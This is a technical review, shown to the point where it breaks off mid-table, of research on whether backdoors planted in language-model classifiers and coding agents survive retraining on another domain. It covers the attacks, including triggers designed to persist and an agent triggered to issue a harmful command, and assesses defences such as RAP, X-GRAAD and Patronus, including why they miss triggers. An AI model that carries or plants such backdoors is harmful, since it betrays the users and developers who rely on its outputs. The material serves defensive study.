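To test whether a backdoor survives a change of domain, researchers poison a model, train it further on clean data from another domain or task, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) again. This simulates what happens when a company downloads a poisoned classifier for film reviews and retrains it on reviews of kitchen equipment.

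Two comparisons help interpret the result. An unpoisoned model retrained the same way gives the baseline flip rate. A poisoned model retrained on data from the attacker's own domain shows how much of any fall in ASR comes from retraining alone.

### Attackers with data from another domain

Kurita and colleagues introduced the basic design of these experiments in 2020. They poisoned BERT with one dataset and retrained it on another for three epochs, or passes through the data. At test time they added one trigger word to each film sentence, three to each social media post and 30 to each email. They compared a simple backdoor, made by ordinary training on poisoned examples, with one designed to survive retraining. In the table, the clean score is accuracy for the film sentences and macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) for the other tasks.

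| User's data | Attacker's data | ASR, simple backdoor | Clean score, simple backdoor | ASR, designed to persist | ASR, unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film sentences) | SST-2 | 100% | 91.5% | 100% | 4.2% |
| SST-2 | IMDb (film reviews) | 14.5% | 83.1% | 100% | 4.2% |
| SST-2 | Yelp (business reviews) | 100% | 90.8% | 100% | 4.2% |
| SST-2 | Amazon (product reviews) | 100% | 91.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
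| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | OffensEval | 99.2% | 78.3% | 100% | 7.3% |
| OffensEval | Twitter | 79.5% | 77.3% | 100% | 7.3% |
| OffensEval | Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 74.2% | 81.2% | 96.7% | 7.3% |
| Enron (email spam) | Enron | 97.1% | 41.0% | 57.8% | 0.4% |
| Enron | Ling-Spam | 97.3% | 41.0% | 60.5% | 0.4% |

In most rows, changing the domain did little to remove the backdoor. For offensive language, the simple backdoor lost 20 to 25 points whether the attacker's data came from Twitter, like the user's, or from a different kind of site. The 97% for spam is misleading because the poisoned model's macro F1 was only 41%, compared with 99% for an unpoisoned model. It probably labels nearly every email as legitimate, with or without a trigger. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is hard to disguise because its signals, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes,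 are so strong.

IMDb is the only substitute dataset that, like SST-2, consists of film reviews, yet it is also the only one from which the simple backdoor failed to carry over. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, repeated this combination and obtained an ASR of 94.2%. Their retrained model also had a clean accuracy of 92.7%, compared with 83.1% in the earlier experiment. The backdoor therefore probably failed in the earlier experiment because poisoning had damaged the model, so that result is weak evidence about transfer between the two domains.

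When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, the simple backdoor did weaken. A model poisoned on SST-2 and retrained on IMDb had an ASR of 34.6%, compared with 8.7% for an unpoisoned model. Retraining on IMDb does not erase a backdoor by itself, because one planted with IMDb data kept an ASR of 98.6%. Yang and colleagues suspect text length matters, because SST-2 training examples average 10 words and IMDb reviews about 230. But length cannot be the whole explanation. In a separate experiment, they took a model already trained on IMDb, poisoned it with SST-2 sentences and tested it on IMDb reviews without further training, and the ASR was 98.6%. A backdoor learned from short texts can therefore work on long ones, but it may withstand retraining less well.

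Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, found more support for the role of length. They also poisoned a model on SST-2 and retrained it on IMDb, but with a higher learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With one trigger word per review, the simple backdoor had an ASR of 11.0%, barely above the 8.6% of an unpoisoned model. The ASR rose to 26.7% with five words and 37.0% with ten. A tester who used only one word would have concluded that retraining had removed the backdoor, when much of it remained and one word was too weak to activate it in a long review.

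### Why rare-word triggers survive

Clean training changes a backdoor only through the weights that it adjusts. For one small training step, Kurita and colleagues write the effect as

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (g_b · g_c)

Here η is the learning rate, g_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean data, and g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the backdoor works well. The dot product sums one term for each model weight. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

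Training on clean data that lack the trigger word gives its embedding no gradient, so the embedding adds nothing to this sum. Some training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, including those with no gradient. When Kurita and colleagues added a little weight decay, the ASR of their persistent backdoor remained at 100%.

Yang and colleagues built an attack that is a good test of this explanation. It changes only the trigger's embedding, which clean training should hardly alter. After retraining on the other film dataset, its ASR was 100% on SST-2 and 98.3% on IMDb, where the simple backdoor's ASR had fallen to 34.6%.

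The trigger's embedding is only part of the explanation for ordinary poisoning. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) took the 200 words whose embeddings had changed most relative to their frequency and reset those embeddings to their original BERT values. They then pruned the model and fine-tuned it on 64 clean SST-2 sentences. This reduced the average ASR to about 11% for three attacks that manipulate the trigger's embedding directly, but the ASR stayed at 100% for the other four attacks. In those four models, other weights must have learned to respond to the trigger, so the backdoor could work even with the word's original embedding.

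A rare trigger word helps a backdoor persist but isn't necessary. Two of those four attacks used a whole sentence of common words as the trigger, and the backdoor survived even though clean data will contain such words and retraining on it will adjust their embeddings. Syntactic triggers, which have no embedding of their own, persisted almost as well. Pruning and fine-tuning on 64 sentences lowered their ASR from 97.5% to 96.6%.

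The amount of retraining matters too. Zhang and colleagues tested fine-tuning alone, using 64 clean examples from the poisoned model's own task, against seven attacks on each of three review datasets. The ASR stayed at almost 100% in all 21 cases. On two harder tasks, which ask how two sentences are related, pruning plus fine-tuning on 512 clean examples still left a sentence trigger with an ASR of at least 94%. These trials assumed a defender with very little data, whereas a user who retrains on tens of thousands of examples changes the model far more.

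### The layer-wise account and the learning rate

Li, Song and colleagues argue that retraining removes simple backdoors because it overwrites the layers that contain them. In their account, ordinary poisoning calculates its loss from the output of the last layer and mostly changes the upper layers. Ordinary fine-tuning also mostly changes the upper layers, because the lower ones hold general knowledge of language that almost any task can use.

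They tested the idea by training a backdoor into the lower layers as well and then fine-tuning the model on clean SST-2 data. When they classified text from each layer's output in turn, the lower layers still responded to the trigger, and the response faded only in the top few. They also compared each layer's representation of a sentence containing the trigger with that of the same sentence with a meaningless substitute for the trigger. The two representations already differed in the lower layers of the model with the layer-wise backdoor, but were similar in the lower layers of a model with a conventional one. Both tests examine the model's internal representations after fine-tuning and don't directly measure how far the weights moved. Both used only BERT and the attacker's own domain.

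This account is compatible with the one based on embeddings. Suppose a trigger adds e × w to a review's score for "positive", where e stands for the trigger's embedding and w for the later weights applied to it. With e = 10 and w = 1, the trigger raises a review's score from −4 to 6, which flips its label to positive. Clean retraining does not change e. If it lowers w to 0.7, the trigger still adds 7 and the label still flips. Once w falls below 0.4, the trigger stops working on this review. A backdoor can therefore lose much of its strength before the ASR falls at all, and then fail quickly.

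Backdoors seem less likely to survive retraining at higher learning rates. On SST-2, all the backdoors that Li and colleagues tested were effective at a learning rate of 0.00002. The conventional ones began to weaken at 0.00005, and their attack success rate (ASR) fell below 50% by 0.00007. Above 0.0001, the model no longer learned the task properly. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the ASR of their persistent backdoor fell from 100% to 65%, whereas reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 left it at 99.7%.

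The attacker's domain mattered more at the higher rate. With both changes to the training settings, the simple backdoor kept an ASR of 39.5% if the attacker had poisoned the model with SST-2 itself, but only 25.5% with Yelp and 14.7% with Amazon. The Amazon model also misclassified 18% of clean sentences, so the backdoor may account for little or none of its 14.7%.

Kurita and colleagues suggest that a learning rate just below the point where training becomes unstable could serve as a countermeasure. Li, Song and colleagues went to 0.0001 for sentiment and 0.00005 for spam, with a single trigger in each text:

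| User's data | Attacker's data | ASR, simple | ASR, layer-wise | ASR, unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 12.0% | 56.5% | 8.9% |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 14.4% | 51.0% | 8.9% |
| IMDb | IMDb | 17.7% | 44.0% | 8.6% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 11.0% | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Ling-Spam | Ling-Spam | 82.1% | 81.2% | 0.7% |
| Ling-Spam | Enron | 44.2% | 79.2% | 0.7% |
| Enron | Enron | 33.6% | 48.4% | 0.4% |
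| Enron | Ling-Spam | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

For SST-2, the high learning rate almost eliminated the simple backdoor whether or not the domain had changed, and it lowered accuracy by about two points. For spam, the change of domain itself made a large difference. Adaptation worked best as a defence in the last row, where the ASR approached the baseline and macro F1 stayed at 98.6%. Even there, a trigger that required two words to occur together kept an ASR of 32.2%. The single-word layer-wise backdoor did not survive this change of domain, so planting a backdoor in the lower layers does not guarantee that it will last.

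### Continual training on code and mathematics

Users often adapt a language model several times, to tasks much further apart than films and kitchen equipment. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, first released in December 2025, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and retrained them in two rounds. The first round used clean SST-2 sentences. The second used MBPP programming exercises and GSM8K maths word problems, mixed in the main experiment with more clean SST-2 data. Developers use this mixing, called replay, to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks.

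The attacker wanted the model to refuse to answer rather than give a false sentiment label. A sentiment model would hardly ever refuse by mistake, so the baseline refusal rate should be close to zero.

The study compares four backdoors. The first, a simple one, used a fixed string of rare tokens. The second used a trigger the attacker chose to be easy to learn at release. The third came from editing the model's weights directly. The attacker designed the fourth to persist, choosing a trigger such that training on the clean task would also tend to strengthen the backdoor.

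| Model | Backdoor | ASR at release | After clean sentiment data | After code, mathematics and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Simple | 100% | 70% | below 30% |
| | Easy to learn | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| | Edited weights | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| | Designed to persist | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Simple | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | Easy to learn | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | Edited weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
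| | Designed to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Simple | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | Easy to learn | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| | Edited weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| | Designed to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cui and colleagues define persistence as the final ASR divided by the ASR at release. Persistence was below 30% in every model for the first two backdoors, and 99% to 100% for the one designed to persist. These results do not show that moving to code and mathematics removes simple backdoors, because in the two larger models the simple backdoor had almost disappeared after the first round, which used sentiment data from the attacker's own domain. The second round also contained sentiment data, so the later losses in the smallest model may not be due to the new tasks either.

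A backdoor also doesn't need a specially chosen trigger to last. The edited weights kept most or all of their effect, though it was never large. In the 2026 survey of fine-tuning security by Li and colleagues, weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were also less effective on modern ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ASR of the easy-to-learn backdoor recovered from 4% to 17% during the second round, so a low ASR after one round of retraining can rise again.

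Cui and colleagues support their design with a bound on the backdoor loss after retraining:

loss after ≤ loss before + (β ÷ 2) × Δ² − υ × Δ × G × cos φ

In this formula, Δ limits how far retraining moves the weights, φ is the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients, G limits the size of those gradients, and β and υ are positive constants. The last term helps the attacker when the gradients point in similar directions. In the smallest model, cos φ was 0.60 for the persistent backdoor and 0.20 for the simple one. The middle term grows with the square of Δ, so the bound rules out a rise in the backdoor loss only while Δ is at most 2υG cos φ ÷ β. Extensive retraining can exceed that limit. The bound also assumes that the model does not get worse at the original clean task.

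### Whether the backdoor was removed or the task forgotten

In one run, Cui and colleagues left the sentiment data out of the second round of training for the Qwen2.5-1.5B model with the persistent backdoor. The ASR fell to 67%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 94% to 81%. When they replayed that data, the ASR was 100% and accuracy was 88%. When they instead froze part of the model during the second round, the ASR was again 100% and sentiment accuracy was 95%, but the model solved only 10% of the programming exercises, compared with 46% in the other two runs.

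If random guessing gives 50%, the model was 44 points better than chance at classifying sentiment before retraining and 31 points better afterwards. It kept about 70% of its advantage, and the backdoor kept 67% of its ASR. The comparison is rough because a model that generates text can also fail by giving neither label. Still, there is no sign here that training on code and mathematics affected the backdoor more than the task it was attached to. The training may have weakened everything the model had learned about sentiment sentences, including its response to the trigger.

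Another round of clean sentiment training could separate the two explanations. If accuracy recovered and the ASR stayed low, retraining would have removed part of the backdoor. If both recovered, the backdoor would have remained in the model and only become harder to activate. The replay run cannot settle this because it included sentiment data throughout, so sentiment accuracy never fell that far. In another run, Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the rounds. The ASR was 99% after code and mathematics and 98% after the clean sentiment data that followed, but sentiment accuracy had never dropped below 90%, so this run does not settle the question either.

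The run without sentiment data covers only one model and only the attack designed to persist, so the study does not show how a simple backdoor would fare under training on code and mathematics alone. When Cui and colleagues retrained a model containing the persistent backdoor on SST-5, which sorts film sentences into five classes rather than two, the ASR remained at 100%. This may be the most relevant result for a company that adapts a film classifier to kitchen reviews.

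### What remains after heavy retraining

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied larger models that work as software agents. The trigger is a comment in a program, which causes the backdoored agent to issue a harmful command. They trained three models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters on clean examples of successful programming work, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for solving tasks. The attacker and the developer used different tasks from the same domain.

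Clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, and after reinforcement learning it was 7%, 20% and 8%. The remaining effect is small but real, since none of the 100 matching inputs without a trigger produced the command. In a text classifier, by contrast, an ASR of 8% could be no more than the baseline flip rate. With the trigger in a different position, the ASR of the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though with 100 inputs this could be chance.

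Zhan and colleagues use Kurita and colleagues' approximation for one training step to derive two predictors of survival: how strongly the trigger is tied to the target before retraining, and how well the clean and backdoor gradients agree. When they varied the backdoor's strength while holding gradient agreement roughly constant, the weakest backdoors ended with an ASR of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. They measure strength by the probability the model assigns to the target output, which can keep rising after the ASR reaches 100%. This helps explain why backdoors that look equally successful at release fade at different speeds, as Souly and colleagues also observed.

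An attacker can use both predictors. A version that Zhan and colleagues refined before release still had attack success rates of 22%, 76% and 36% in the three models after all the training. The attacker had no access to the developer's data and used other examples from the same field.

### Trigger type and a change in wording

Most of these experiments use words or short strings as triggers. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compared other types of trigger in OpenFlamingo, a model that answers questions about images. Liang and colleagues used a language model to lengthen or summarise the questions in the attacker's training data, then tested the backdoor on image captioning with ordinary questions. They scored each attack by how much of its original ASR it kept. The style trigger was sensitive to the change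 in wording, while triggers made of special characters remained largely effective, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the rarity of such characters in ordinary training text.

The result fits the earlier point about text classifiers, that a rare string is either present or absent while a style can be present to varying degrees. Three differences limit the comparison. The style trigger was already weak before the wording changed, because it altered fewer than seven characters on average. The questions were brief instructions about an image, whereas a review classifier has only the text. No one retrained the model on clean data afterwards, so the experiment tests whether a backdoor works on different text, not whether it survives adaptation.

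Retraining might widen the gap. If a company adapts a classifier to tweets, the clean data will contain many informal sentences with correct labels. These could teach the model to ignore a tweet-style trigger, but not a rare string that never appears in them. However, the syntactic trigger that Zhang and colleagues tested survived a small amount of retraining in its own domain, so a trigger without rare words is not necessarily fragile. Testing a style trigger in a classifier would also require the control that Shen and colleagues recommend, since rewriting alone can change the label. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by using "banana" as the target output, which an image model is unlikely to give by accident.

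### When adaptation can count as a defence

A fall in ASR is evidence that retraining removed the backdoor only if the ASR reaches that of an unpoisoned model retrained in the same way, and if the classifier still works. The experiment that retrained a Ling-Spam model on Enron, with a simple one-word trigger, comes close to meeting this standard. The Qwen model doesn't meet it, because it lost much of its ability to classify sentiment. A model tested with a single trigger word in a 230-word review doesn't meet it either. Because retraining can leave a backdoor weakened but recoverable, the ASR should also stay low after another round of training on the original task.

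The company in the example cannot check any of this directly, because it does not know the trigger. It could plant a simple backdoor in a copy of a clean model and see whether its usual retraining removes it. Removal is more likely with plenty of clean examples and a fairly high learning rate, and would be mildly reassuring about attackers who had only altered some training data. It would give almost no evidence about attackers who had expected the model to be retrained. Backdoors planted by such attackers kept an ASR above 96% in Kurita and colleagues' sentiment and toxicity experiments at the usual learning rate, and 99% or more in Cui and colleagues' main experiment.

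A backdoor that survives retraining can still be detected. When Cui and colleagues tested their persistent backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B against a filter that examines the model's internal activations, the filter caught 99% of triggered inputs with a false alarm rate of 10%. Because retraining may not remove a backdoor, a company that adapts a downloaded model still needs a separate defence that works on text from the new domain.

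## Defences tested on models poisoned in another domain

Fine-tuning a poisoned model on text from a new domain can leave the backdoor in place, so the user needs a defence that catches triggers in that text. To test such a defence, researchers poison a model in one domain, fine-tune it in another and confirm that the attack success rate (ASR) is still high. They then run the defence on inputs from the second domain. Any further fall in ASR comes from the defence, because the backdoor had already survived fine-tuning.

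### Early tests of RAP and DAN

In their 2021 paper on RAP, a filter that adds a word to each input and measures how far the target label's probability drops, Yang and colleagues tested filters on models poisoned in another domain. They poisoned BERT on Yelp, Amazon or Jigsaw data, then fine-tuned it on clean IMDb reviews or clean tweets. One attack was Kurita and colleagues' persistent backdoor, with two rare words in each triggered text, and the other used a sentence as the trigger. The attack success rate stayed at 96% or more in every case. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that each filter missed with its threshold set for 1% false alarms.

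| Poisoned on | Fine-tuned on | Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | IMDb | Two rare words | 45.6% | 33.6% | 0.6% |
| Yelp | IMDb | Sentence | 58.4% | 82.9% | 2.2% |
| Amazon | IMDb | Two rare words | 22.8% | 51.7% | 8.9% |
| Amazon | IMDb | Sentence | 10.6% | 97.9% | 0.6% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | Two rare words | 42.8% | 52.6% | 4.1% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | Sentence | 70.6% | 93.2% (at 0.5% false alarms) | 0.0% |

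Yang and colleagues expected fine-tuning to weaken the backdoor, so they adjusted RAP for this test. The added word had to lower the probability for clean text by 0.05 to 0.2, instead of the usual 0.1 to 0.3.

A year later, Chen and colleagues obtained much worse results for RAP when they compared it with DAN, their own filter, which measures how far a text's internal features lie from those of clean text. They poisoned BERT on IMDb or Yelp, fine-tuned it on the short film sentences of SST-2 and set each filter for 5% false alarms. Averaged over five attacks, the filters missed these shares of triggered inputs:

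| Poisoned on | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 63.6% | 43.7% | 21.6% | 0.01% |
| Yelp | 76.9% | 45.2% | 79.1% | 0.00% |

The ONION figure for Yelp is the mean of the five individual results. Chen and colleagues report an average of 56.5%, which does not match those results.

RAP's results varied widely with the attack and the attacker's data. Against Kurita and colleagues' backdoor, it missed none of the triggered texts when the attacker had used IMDb and all of them when the attacker had used Yelp. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to fine-tuning, which weakens the backdoor's resistance to an added word. The ASR was almost 100% in both cases. It doesn't measure this resistance, because a triggered sentence counts as a success however easily another word could change the prediction. The two teams may also have used different limits for the drop in probability.

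Chen and colleagues calculated DAN's class averages and threshold from clean SST-2 sentences, using the fine-tuned model, and tested DAN only on text from the domain they had fitted it to. Its near-perfect results therefore do not show that its measurements carry over between domains.

### Six defences against BadPre

In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a model during pre-training, without knowing what task the model would later be used for. The model learns to predict wrong words when a trigger is present, and the trigger also disrupts classifiers that users build from the model.

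Das and colleagues used this attack in 2025 to test X-GRAAD, a defence that looks for a word that dominates both the model's attention and its gradients, and corrupts that word's spelling. They fine-tuned a BadPre version of BERT on SST-2 for three epochs and compared six defences. The last column of the table gives their results for three attacks that poisoned BERT on SST-2 itself: ordinary rare-word poisoning, Kurita and colleagues' persistent backdoor, and a word-substitution attack.

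| Defence | Clean accuracy, BadPre | ASR, BadPre | ASR, attacks on SST-2 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 93.0% | 20.8% | 12.2% to 15.3% |
| RAP | 93.0% | 92.9% | 0.2%, 100% and 100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 94.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| MEFT | 93.5% | 95.4% | 99.8% to 100% |
| PURE | 93.2% | 76.0% | 14.9% to 44.4% |
| X-GRAAD | 92.2% | 0.3% | 0% |

Without a change of domain, clean fine-tuning and MEFT failed just as badly, and RAP failed against two of the three attacks. The change of domain therefore cannot be the main reason for their results against BadPre. Only ONION and PURE did clearly worse against BadPre than in all three other tests, but the attack had changed along with the domain. X-GRAAD's ASR rose only from 0% to 0.3%.

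ONION chooses which words to delete using a separate language model, not the classifier, so how the attacker planted the backdoor should make little difference. The 2022 results of Chen and colleagues fit this. With ONION in place, the attack still succeeded on 17.4% of SST-2 inputs with a rare-word trigger when Chen and colleagues had poisoned the model on SST-2, and on 17.5% when they used BadPre. These attacks probably succeeded because the trigger did not look improbable enough to delete, or because ONION deleted a word that carried the sentiment.

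Ordinary poisoning trains the model to give the target label whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the text contains. RAP relies on a side effect of this training, which is that the label resists an added word. BadPre has no target label during training. Its trigger changes the model's internal features, and the classifier that the user adds later happens to turn this change into a label. Nothing in this process makes that label resistant to an added word.

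This explanation may not account for all of RAP's failure in the comparison by Das and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found that RAP missed 46.6% of BadPre inputs, which is far below 93%. For ordinary rare-word poisoning on IMDb with no change of domain, Das and colleagues report an ASR of 96.3% after RAP, whereas the RAP and DAN papers both report that RAP missed 0.2% or less. Part of the difference may therefore come from how Das and colleagues set up RAP.

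Clean fine-tuning repeats a treatment that the backdoor has already survived, since the model had become a classifier by training on clean SST-2 sentences.

MEFT adds a step before fine-tuning on clean data. To suppress the backdoor, it first trains the model towards maximum entropy, meaning equal probabilities for all classes. If this step uses only clean text, the model can learn to give uncertain answers without losing the features that the trigger activates. Clean fine-tuning would then restore both the confident answers and the backdoor.

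PURE removes attention heads that do little on clean text, until accuracy falls below a limit. This works if the backdoor relies on such heads. A backdoor from pre-training may share heads with ordinary language processing, and PURE would then stop before reaching them. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports a similar problem when removing neurons to defend against POR, another pre-training backdoor attack. Removing a few neurons that were inactive on clean text lowered clean accuracy but left the triggers effective. Removing more reduced both clean accuracy and the triggers' effectiveness.

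X-GRAAD works because the trigger still dominates attention and gradients after fine-tuning, and changing one or two of its characters disables it. But an ASR of 0.3% is lower than one would expect. The target label was negative, and the classifier still mislabels 7.8% of clean sentences. Unless almost all of these are negative sentences labelled positive, it should label more than 0.3% of positive sentences negative even without a trigger. Das and colleagues may have counted only sentences that the model classified correctly without the trigger.

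The DAN filter stopped BadPre before X-GRAAD did. In 2022, it missed only 0.45% of BadPre inputs on SST-2, with a false alarm rate of 4.6%, but Das and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. DAN's advantage is uncertain, though, because Hu and colleagues later found it much weaker on SST-2.

### What the BadPre test leaves open

The comparison covers one target dataset and one model, BERT, which is the only model BadPre exists for. Adding a second dataset may be difficult, as Chen and colleagues left IMDb out of their own BadPre test because none of the attack's triggers reached a high ASR there. The triggers are short, rare words, the kind X-GRAAD assumes. X-GRAAD's results also vary on other models. Without any change of domain, Das and colleagues found that it left an ASR on AG News of up to 27% with RoBERTa and up to 49% with DeBERTa.

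The threshold is the part of X-GRAAD that matters most for domain shift. Das and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of scores on clean SST-2 sentences and then tested the defence on other SST-2 sentences. Because the threshold came from the same kind of text as the test, the test can detect a signal failure but not a calibration failure.

### Patronus

Patronus, which Zhao and colleagues released in December 2025, looks for triggers in a downloaded model before the user fine-tunes it, because the triggers stay the same even when fine-tuning changes the model's features. DAN could still use features in the earlier tests because Chen and colleagues measured those features after fine-tuning.

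The search exploits the fact that attacks such as POR and NeuBA teach a model to produce a fixed internal output, or feature vector, for each trigger. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In a backdoored BERT, different texts with the same trigger had an average similarity of 0.99 to one another, but only 0.08 to clean texts. In a clean BERT, the corresponding figures were 0.65 and 0.97.

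Patronus starts with eight random words and inserts them into clean text. It then uses gradients to estimate which replacement words would group texts with the same candidate more tightly and push different groups apart. After several updates, it accepts a candidate word as a trigger if

similarity(text, text + word) < 0.4

and

similarity(text A + word, text B + word) > 0.9

In one backdoored model, the real trigger "ak" scored −0.004 on the first measure and 0.9999 on the second, while the harmless word "housemates" scored 0.93 and 0.72. Patronus then excludes the triggers it has found and searches again, for five rounds by default.

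The user can block inputs that contain these triggers or repair the model. In adversarial fine-tuning, the user adds the triggers to training examples for the task but keeps the correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the triggers. Adversarial pre-training happens before the model is trained on the task. It teaches the model to produce the same features with and without each trigger, while keeping its features for clean text close to those of a frozen copy.

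Zhao and colleagues found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models and none in 15 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. Finding every trigger was harder. After five rounds, they had recovered 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of longer trigger words that the model splits into several tokens.

The tests of the repairs used BERT and nine classification datasets covering sentiment, offensive language, spam and news topics. The attacker had poisoned the model with Wikipedia text and knew nothing about these tasks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for one version of the POR attack. RECIPE is an older repair that continues pre-training on a small amount of unrelated text while penalising large weights.

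| Dataset | Clean model | No defence | ONION | X-GRAAD | RECIPE | Patronus, fine-tuning | Patronus, pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.0% | 99.6% | 58.0% | 90.5% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| IMDb | 9.3% | 99.7% | 48.0% | 59.0% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| SST-5 | 25.3% | 100% | 56.8% | 96.6% | 52.1% | 29.1% | 30.7% |
| Yelp | 12.1% | 95.4% | 41.3% | 73.3% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
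| OLID (offensive tweets) | 30.9% | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 54.5% | 31.1% | 45.6% |
| Twitter | 7.4% | 99.7% | 62.5% | 92.2% | 12.5% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Enron | 0.4% | 35.4% | 9.9% | 35.0% | 6.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Ling-Spam | 4.1% | 98.1% | 35.2% | 60.1% | 5.0% | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| AG News | 5.6% | 91.4% | 38.5% | 95.4% | 13.9% | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Adversarial fine-tuning brought the ASR to within four points of the clean model's rate, or below it, on all nine datasets. Adversarial pre-training did nearly as well except on OLID, where some of the backdoor probably remained. Neither method reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.8 points on any dataset. The remaining 29% ASR on SST-5 is mostly ordinary error, since the clean model gives the target label to 25% of the same inputs.

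ONION reduced SST-2 accuracy from 91.9% to 78.9% in this experiment. Das and colleagues report no such loss, but they give the same accuracy for ONION as for RAP in the BadPre test and in nearly all their other tests on BERT, so the ONION figure may have been measured before any words were deleted.

### Why X-GRAAD failed in the Patronus tests

With X-GRAAD, the attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 was still 90.5% in this test, compared with 0.3% in the BadPre test. Both tests used BERT and an attacker who did not know the task. Against NeuBA on SST-2, X-GRAAD reduced the ASR only from 75.9% to 57.5%.

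The number of triggers in each text could explain much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues inserted each trigger three times when poisoning the models. If their test inputs also contained three copies, they would split the model's attention. Under X-GRAAD's formula, a single token with 30% of the attention and 30% of the gradient in a text of 20 tokens scores 30. If three copies each receive 10%, each scores only 2, which may be no higher than an ordinary word's score. Even if X-GRAAD flagged the text and corrupted one copy, the other two could still activate the backdoor, so changing the threshold could not fully fix the problem.

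The type of attack may matter too. BadPre disturbs word predictions, while POR and NeuBA produce a fixed internal output, which may leave a different pattern of attention and gradients. An experiment that varied the number of trigger words within each attack could separate the effect of trigger count from that of attack type. Until then, X-GRAAD's success against BadPre is weak evidence that it can stop other backdoors planted during pre-training.

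Patronus has only been tested on attacks that suit its search. A backdoor planted by poisoning a Yelp classifier may not give each trigger its own tight group of features. The user also has to search for single tokens and longer words separately, because against POR neither search found triggers of the other kind. Patronus does not search for syntax or style triggers. Zhao and colleagues argue that a simple check could catch Bible-style text, since such inputs had an average similarity of 0.99 to one another, compared with 0.88 for clean inputs. Under domain shift, that check could wrongly flag clean text, because a new collection of it may also have a uniform style.

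### Thresholds set on another domain

None of these evaluations of RAP, DAN, X-GRAAD and Patronus sets an input filter's threshold on one domain and tests it on another. The thresholds for RAP, DAN and X-GRAAD were set using clean text from the same dataset on which the filter was then tested. Patronus's filter has no score to calibrate because it blocks any input that contains a listed word. It can still raise more false alarms in a new domain, because only 53% of the words that the search flagged were triggers the attacker had planted, and any of the others could be common in the user's text.

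Zhao and colleagues did change the text used for the search. They poisoned models with Wikipedia text and looked for triggers using either Wikipedia or news articles:

| Attack | Triggers found with Wikipedia | Triggers found with news |
|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| POR, version 1 | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| POR, version 2 | 83.3% | 87.5% |

The whole experiment has only 60 triggers, so these differences amount to one or two triggers per attack. The search seems to tolerate a moderate change of text. But the experiment measures how many triggers the search finds, not how many clean inputs a filter flags, and both sources are edited English prose.

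Other results suggest that settings do not transfer well. Yang and colleagues found that the best share of words for STRIP to replace ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the dataset and attack. They chose the best value for each case, which a defender cannot do without knowing the attack. Das and colleagues had to lower X-GRAAD's threshold from the 95th to the 65th percentile for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT whose scores were lower and less spread out. At that setting, X-GRAAD alters about 35% of clean inputs instead of 5%. In one test on SST-2, ALBERT's clean accuracy was 81.5% with X-GRAAD and at least 91% with every other defence. These results come from a change of model, but a new domain could shift the scores in the same way.

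A direct test could reuse one of Chen and colleagues' models, poisoned on Yelp and fine-tuned on SST-2. Researchers would set DAN's threshold on clean SST-2 sentences and then, without changing the model, run the filter on clean and triggered Yelp reviews, which are about seven times as long. If the false alarm rate rose but the AUC stayed high, the company could correct the threshold using new clean text. If the AUC fell, it would need a different filter.

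## Experiments with noisy, misspelt and reworded text

A change of domain often brings a change in how carefully people write. A company that moves its film classifier to tweets or customer emails will meet misspellings and odd phrasing as well as new topics. Researchers have tested backdoors and defences on such text, but they use "noise" for four different designs:

| Where the noise is | What it may do | What researchers have measured |
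|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | Cause false alarms | Only indirect evidence, such as accuracy lost on informal text |
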